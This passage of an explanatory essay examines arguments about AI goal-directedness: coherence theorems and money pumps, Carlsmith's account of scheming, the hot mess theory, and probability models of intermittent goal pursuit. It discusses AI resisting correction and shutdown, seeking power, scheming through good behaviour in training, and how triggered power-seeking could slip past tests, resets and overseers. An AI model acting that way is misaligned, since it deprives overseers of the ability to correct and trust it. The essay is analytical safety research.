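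4. Such a system will therefore probably seek resources and resist correction, at great cost to people.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) sketches a similar argument, in which a superintelligent machine might overthrow civilisation simply because that would be a useful step in many plans. He thinks this outcome is unlikely.

The claims in the argument place different demands on goal-directedness.

| Claim | Strong pursuit? | Lasting pursuit? | Distant goals? |
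|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI pursues goals coherently | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resources and freedom from interference help | No | Yes | Yes |
| The goal may be slightly wrong | No | No | No |
| A slightly wrong goal is dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim about resources depends on how far ahead the goal extends. Suppose a system's goal is to produce as many units of something as possible. It can produce one unit per hour, or it could instead spend ten hours acquiring enough computing power to double its output. If its goal covers *T* hours, it produces *T* units by starting at once and 2(*T* − 10) by acquiring the computing power first. The second approach produces more only if *T* is more than 20. A system with a 15-hour task therefore has no reason to acquire the computing power, but a system with a goal covering a year would produce 17,500 units instead of 8,760 by doing so.

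The same calculation shows that the detour helps only if pursuit lasts. If a system with a year-long goal will stop pursuing it after 15 hours, the detour gives it 10 units instead of 15. It might still take the detour if it doesn't foresee stopping.

MEG often can't distinguish a means from the end it serves, but that hardly matters here, because an observer could detect that a system is seeking resources without knowing what the resources are for.

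### Money pumps

Much of the support for the claim that capable AI will be coherent comes from coherence arguments, which concern agents whose preferences conflict. Suppose an AI agent that rents servers for a company would pay $1 to swap server A for server B, $1 to swap B for C, and $1 to swap C for A. A supplier who offers the three swaps in turn is running what philosophers call a money pump, and the agent ends up with server A again and $3 less.

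According to the coherence argument, only an agent that maximises expected utility is safe from such losses. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. On this argument, a very capable AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser because it wouldn't throw away things it values.

The theorem that people cite most often comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent's preferences fit some expected-utility calculation exactly when they meet four conditions:

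- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gambles between A and C are better than B and others are worse.

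Money pumps don't appear in any of these conditions. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none showing that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss. Some philosophers defend the conditions with money-pump arguments, but Thornley thinks the arguments rely on a doubtful assumption about how agents with incomplete preferences would act.

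Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent has no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. An indifferent agent would take the egg with the extra dollar, so this agent isn't indifferent but has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

The gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump, in which it might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. The agent avoids the loss even though no expected-utility calculation fits its preferences.

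To prove that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, Thornley assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face. Real agents usually don't, as one commenter objected. But Thornley needs only to show that a capable agent could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, and his example does that.

Rohin Shah, whose argument about the twitching creature came up earlier, replied with a small coherence theorem of his own. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the amount an agent would pay to switch from *x* to *y*, with a negative number meaning that someone would have to pay the agent. If nobody can pump money out of the agent, then

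$$P(x,y)>0\ \text{ and }\ P(y,z)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(z,x)<0.$$

Otherwise the agent would pay for the first two switches, demand nothing for the third, and end up back at *x* with less money. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only circular preferences, which is a much weaker constraint than expected-utility maximisation. By the end of the exchange, they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

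### From consistent preferences to goals

Shah objected in 2018 that an expected-utility maximiser need not pursue anything that would worry us, as the twitching creature shows. His objection would hold even if the coherence theorems were as strong as people thought. In his exchange with Thornley, Shah said that the case for AI risk can't rest on coherence theorems alone. It also needs an argument that AI will be goal-directed, and he thinks there are plausible ones.

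One such argument comes from how companies train AI. If training scores a system on what it achieves, a system that works towards outcomes scores higher than one that goes round in circles. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker role for coherence. She argues that a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out, and that a creature isn't coherent just because an outside observer can make sense of its behaviour. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they agree. Similarly, an AI system with conflicting preferences has a reason to resolve them, and so do its makers.

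Grace thinks resolving such conflicts usually makes a system more goal-directed, because conflict wastes effort. She compares the conflict to two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. If one drives north for an hour at 60 km/h and the other then drives east for an hour at the same speed, they end up 85 km from where they started. Either driver alone would have gone 120 km in those two hours. If the second driver goes south instead, they end up where they started.

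A lapse wastes less effort than a conflict. A driver who naps for one of the two hours still gets 60 km closer to the destination. So the pressure Grace describes is stronger against an agent whose goals undo each other's work than against one that sometimes stops working.

She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong enough to make advanced AI goal-directed, and notes that it hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also doesn't always favour goals that stay the same. In one of her examples, a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. A trader could sell it a red ball for fifteen every Tuesday and buy the ball back for ten every Wednesday. But if the creature really cares more about having red balls on Tuesdays, it is getting what it wants, and its own preferences give it no reason to change. Its makers might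 have a reason to change it if they value red balls the same every day and have to replace the five blue balls it loses each week. An AI whose goals change from hour to hour could also be coherent, and the pressure for steadier goals would have to come from the people who build and use it.

### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2025) disputes the assumption that capable AI would make itself safe from money pumps. Competitive markets haven't eliminated circular preferences from companies. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. If three directors rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

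Bales argues that protection from money pumps is less valuable than it seems. It helps only if someone is able and willing to exploit the particular inconsistency, and even then, a fraudster can usually cheat a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as learning more about financial markets. He also notes that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing involves an agent that would pay a fixed amount to avoid even the tiniest risk of some outcome, but that agent doesn't face a guaranteed loss.

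He still thinks a more modest claim may be right. Pressure to perform well could push AI towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a real danger. But to predict anything from this, we would need to know roughly what the AI's utility function rewards.

These criticisms leave the claim about coherent pursuit with much less mathematical support than many writers assumed. The case for it now depends mostly on what developers train systems to do, which researchers can study directly.

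### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system could be goal-directed. A system with clean goal-directedness holds its goal in something like a slot, separate from the machinery that pursues it, so someone could change the goal without changing the machinery. In a system with messy goal-directedness, goals, beliefs, habits and skills are tangled together, and many of them become active only in particular circumstances.

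Carlsmith puts people somewhere between flexible planning and messiness. They can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, but they also reach for cookies they didn't want until they walked past the jar. Messiness has advantages too. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would fail in a cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith therefore expects AI at or somewhat above human level to remain partly messy.

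He thinks messy goal-directedness is quite compatible with worries about AI seeking power, since people are messy and still seek power. He is less sure that it is enough for scheming, by which he means behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation that it will help the schemer gain power, and the schemer has to be ready to stop behaving well when that would serve the plan better. If a model is helpful mainly because of ingrained habits, its helpfulness may not depend on any such calculation.

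Messiness could also make a schemer worse at its job. In Carlsmith's example, two equally able people apply to work on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work, while Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job less well, however hard he tries, because the animals' suffering distracts him. If AI systems are like this, training might favour a model that likes its tasks over a schemer that performs them for another reason. Carlsmith accepts that AI could be different, and that many people perform well in jobs they don't care about.

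Carlsmith's distinction limits what a high score on an ordinary task can show. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, adapts its play in order to win, so a measure could reasonably give it a high score for the goal of winning. But Carlsmith notes that it would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power. A model can have a GD near 1 at stacking blocks and still be incapable of scheming. A messy system could also have a low average score for seeking power, because its desire for power, like the desire for the cookies, becomes active only when something triggers it.

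Carlsmith himself says that confusion about goal-directedness is one of the likeliest ways in which thinking about AI alignment could be badly wrong.

### Accidents instead of plans

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay predicts that AI will become less coherent as it becomes more intelligent. He called this the hot mess theory and used the survey of animals, people, organisations and AI models as an informal test of it. In his view, the usual argument for AI risk assumes that superintelligent machines will be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or institution. He instead expects AI failures to be more like industrial accidents or misinformation.

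The survey weakly supports the theory. Eleven people did the ranking, and they largely agreed about which entities were intelligent but disagreed widely about which were coherent. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that intelligent creatures may seem incoherent only because people can't follow their plans. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

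Hägele and colleagues built on the essay when they measured error-incoherence, and they forecast that advanced AI will sometimes cause accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their revised summary, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. Some of their evidence concerns resistance to shutdown, the behaviour that worries people most. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 how it would respond to being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time. That counts against a fixed determination to avoid shutdown, though what a model says it would do may differ from what it does when someone is about to disconnect it.

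They also offer two general reasons to expect incoherence. The first is that small random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and actions in the real world are often irreversible. The second is that only a vanishingly small share of all possible systems that change over time pursue a single fixed objective, so a system has to be trained to do so. Critics replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which language models do very well. The comparison is fair, because although it takes work to make a system pursue a goal coherently, AI companies are doing that work.

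The critics' main rebuttal is that developers are deliberately selecting for coherence over long periods, because customers want AI that can finish long projects. The lengthening time horizons METR has measured suggest that developers are succeeding. Sohl-Dickstein's earlier reply, that companies reduce the amount of error without controlling its kind, is compatible with this. If an AI can finish a week-long project, we can't count on it being too scattered to carry out a long plan. But we can't infer from this whether its remaining failures will follow such a plan.

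Part of the forecast also depends on developers choosing the right training objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's average departure from its training objective (*m*) and that objective's departure from what the developers really wanted (*s*). The total error is then

$$\text{error}=(m+s)^2+\text{variance}.$$

Suppose *m* is 0.2, *s* is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09. The error is 0.18, half of it variance. As the model becomes more capable, *m* and the variance approach zero, but *s* stays at 0.1 because the model is learning the wrong objective more and more accurately. The error falls to 0.01, none of it variance. A very capable model with a badly chosen objective would therefore fail coherently even if the rest of the forecast were right. Hägele and colleagues accept this and say it makes research on badly chosen objectives, and on models that exploit flaws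 in them, relatively more important.

### Variable errors can still do harm

In a forum discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critic tried to list the premises of the essay's argument. One was that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. This premise is hard to believe, because people have driven many simpler animals to extinction even though, by Sohl-Dickstein's own account, people are less coherent than those animals.

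Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this objection. He suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. On this estimate, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8. A much less coherent system, with a capability of 100 of which it applies 30 per cent coherently, has an effectiveness of 30, nearly four times as high.

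Errors that vary between runs may still share a dangerous step. If a model picks one of ten wrong goals at random for each run, and more computing power would help with all ten, the model could begin every run by trying to get more computing power.

Accidents don't require a plan. If a careless action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and AI systems take a million such actions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Hägele and colleagues predict accidents, so their forecast affects what kind of harm to prepare for more than whether to expect harm.

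Sohl-Dickstein thinks one advantage of incoherence is that it gives people more warning. A supercoherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might cooperate until it turned on people, whereas an incoherent one would make obvious mistakes all along. But an AI could make obvious mistakes most of the time and competently pursue a wrong goal the rest of the time. Its mistakes would then warn people that it was unreliable, but not that it had a wrong goal. He also offers a useful sign to watch for. If coherence starts to rise with intelligence, the more frightening failure, in which a coherent AI turns on people, becomes more likely.

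### Ten steps in a row

How dangerous occasional pursuit is depends on how the active steps are arranged. Suppose a system can do serious harm only by pursuing a harmful goal for ten consecutive steps, in an episode that is ten steps long. The system pursues that goal half the time. If each step is independent of the others, like a series of coin tosses, the chance that all ten are active is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}.$$

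If the goal is instead active throughout some episodes and inactive throughout others, the chance is 1 in 2. The two systems have the same average, but the second is 512 times as likely to do harm.

Real systems probably fall between these extremes. If a system has probability *s* of switching between active and inactive after each step, it still spends half its time in each state, and the chance of ten active steps in a row is ½(1 − *s*)⁹.

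| Chance of switching after each step | Chance that all ten steps are active |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent steps) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0% (whole episodes) | 50% |

A system that is more goal-directed on average isn't necessarily more dangerous, because some harms require many goal-directed steps in a row. Suppose one system has a 90 per cent chance of being goal-directed at each step, independently of the others, while a second is goal-directed throughout half of its episodes and not at all in the rest. The first has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten such steps in a row, and the second has a 50 per cent chance. If the harm takes fifty steps, the first system's chance drops to about 0.5 per cent, while the second's is still 50 per cent, provided its episodes are long enough.

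The independent case is also less reassuring if the system runs for a long time and can do harm at any point. A system that is active half the time has about a 38 per cent chance of being active for ten steps in a row at least once in 1,000 independent steps.

The all-or-nothing responses to changed instructions in *Inherited Goal Drift* suggest that goals don't come and go at random. But the experimenters made those changes, so the results are little evidence of how often a model would switch goals by itself. Error-incoherence can't settle that question either, because it only compares separate runs.

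### Pursuit that resumes

The example so far assumes that a single lapse undoes all earlier progress. That is realistic for a task like holding a door shut, but many AI agents keep files, notes or a memory of earlier work. An agent that can pick up where it left off needs ten active steps in total, which don't have to be consecutive.

A system that is active at each step with an independent chance of one half has about a 1 per cent chance of ten active steps in a row within 30 steps, but a 98 per cent chance of at least ten in total. If the harm requires ten active steps in total, this system needs 20 steps on average to finish, compared with 10 for a system that is always active. A system that is active only a tenth of the time needs 100 steps on average, but it still finishes if nothing stops it, so its lapses delay the harm without preventing it.

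Delay still helps, because it gives overseers more time to discover the plan. If they have a 1 per cent chance of discovering it at each step, whether or not the system is working on it, they have about a 10 per cent chance of discovering it within 10 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100.

They can also try to undo the system's progress. If, after every 15 steps, they delete its notes and revoke any access it has gained, a system that is active half the time has only a 15 per cent chance of finishing within each 15-step period. Its chance of success over 30 steps falls from 98 per cent to 28 per cent. These resets don't stop a system that pursues the goal without a break, because it finishes in ten steps.

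Notes help a goal persist only if the system that reads them takes up the same goal, as agents often did with inherited records in *Inherited Goal Drift*. An agent that usually rechecks its instructions before acting on old notes would be less likely to take up the old goal. To test whether an agent resumes an abandoned goal, experimenters can interrupt it partway through, give it other work, and then return its notes.

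### Which risk arguments change

The argument that capability alone leads to a permanent, far-reaching goal is weaker if goal-directedness comes in degrees and varies over time. Coherence theorems never established that capability alone leads to such a goal, and a system can be very good at hour-long tasks without pursuing any goal beyond them. An AI is also less likely to hide its aims for years if it has no lasting memory and its goals often lapse.

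Other arguments stay as strong as before. A developer can choose the wrong objective whether or not a model pursues it steadily, and a model that pursues the wrong objective in every task can do a great deal of harm without any plan that outlasts a task. Accidents and harms that take a single action don't depend on persistence either. A system that pursues a harmful goal half the time has a 1 in 2 chance of doing such harm at a given step, however its active steps are arranged.

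Measuring goal-directedness from moment to moment makes arguments about scheming more precise, because the people making them have to specify what makes the goal active. Suppose a system seeks power at only one step in a thousand. If those steps are random, it will almost certainly miss a rare opportunity that lasts for one step. A system with the same average that seeks power exactly when an opportunity appears will never miss one, and tests that include no such opportunities would not detect its power-seeking.

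The same reasoning applies to several copies of one model. If a plan needs ten copies to act at the same moment, and each is active half the time independently of the others, the chance is again 1 in 1,024. If the same news or message activates them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 2. To know how dangerous a model's occasional lapses are, a developer would therefore need to measure how long they last, what triggers them, whether the model later resumes what it was doing, and whether its copies lapse together.
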